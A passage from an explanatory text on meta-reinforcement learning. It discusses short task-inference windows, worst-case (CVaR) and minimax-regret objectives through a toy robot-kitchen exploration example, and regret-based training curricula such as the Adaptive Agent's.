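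A separate part of the same system infers the task from the last 48 steps only. Evidence about an old task drops out of this short window automatically, which is useful if tasks change. But as noted earlier, it also means that the robot eventually forgets a burnt dinner. Najar and colleagues leave changing tasks to future work and suggest that their agent's episode summaries could include how recent each episode is. An agent could then learn how quickly to discount old evidence instead of dropping it at a fixed age.

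### Training for the worst tasks

A high average return can hide very poor results on a few tasks. One remedy is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary objective, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the return on the worst task.

In the oven kitchen, this remedy discourages exploration. Over $N$ dinners, a robot that stays with the hob earns $N/2$ everywhere. One that tries the oven first earns $N$ in good kitchens and $(N-1)/2$ in bad ones, which make up 70% of the total. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 or less, only bad kitchens count for the exploring robot, so it always scores slightly lower and should never try the oven, however long it stays. For larger $\alpha$, exploring pays if

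$$N > \frac{0.7}{\alpha - 0.7}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the familiar two and a third dinners. At $\alpha = 0.8$ it is already seven.

Mutti and Tamar's criterion instead minimises the worst regret, which favours exploring when there are two or more dinners. A robot that stays with the hob has a regret of $N/2$ in good kitchens, while one that tries the oven first never has a regret above $\tfrac12$. A robot's return may be low only because the kitchen offers little to earn, whereas high regret means that a better-informed agent would have earned more.

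The Adaptive Agent's curriculum keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. From time to time it tests a new random task, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if its estimated regret is higher. The estimate uses only the last episode, so the curriculum favors tasks that the agent still handles badly after it has had a chance to adapt. A simpler curriculum compares the agent with a policy that does nothing and discards tasks that look too easy or too hard to learn from.

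Both curricula gave much better results than uniform sampling, on first attempts and after several episodes. The regret-based one was the better of the two, particularly when the agent had many episodes. (Each agent in this comparison comes from a single training run, though the team saw little variation between runs elsewhere.)

These scores are medians over tasks drawn at random from the task distribution, not over the hardest tasks. Training on a different mixture of tasks would not improve a perfect optimiser's performance on such random draws. It helped here because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from.
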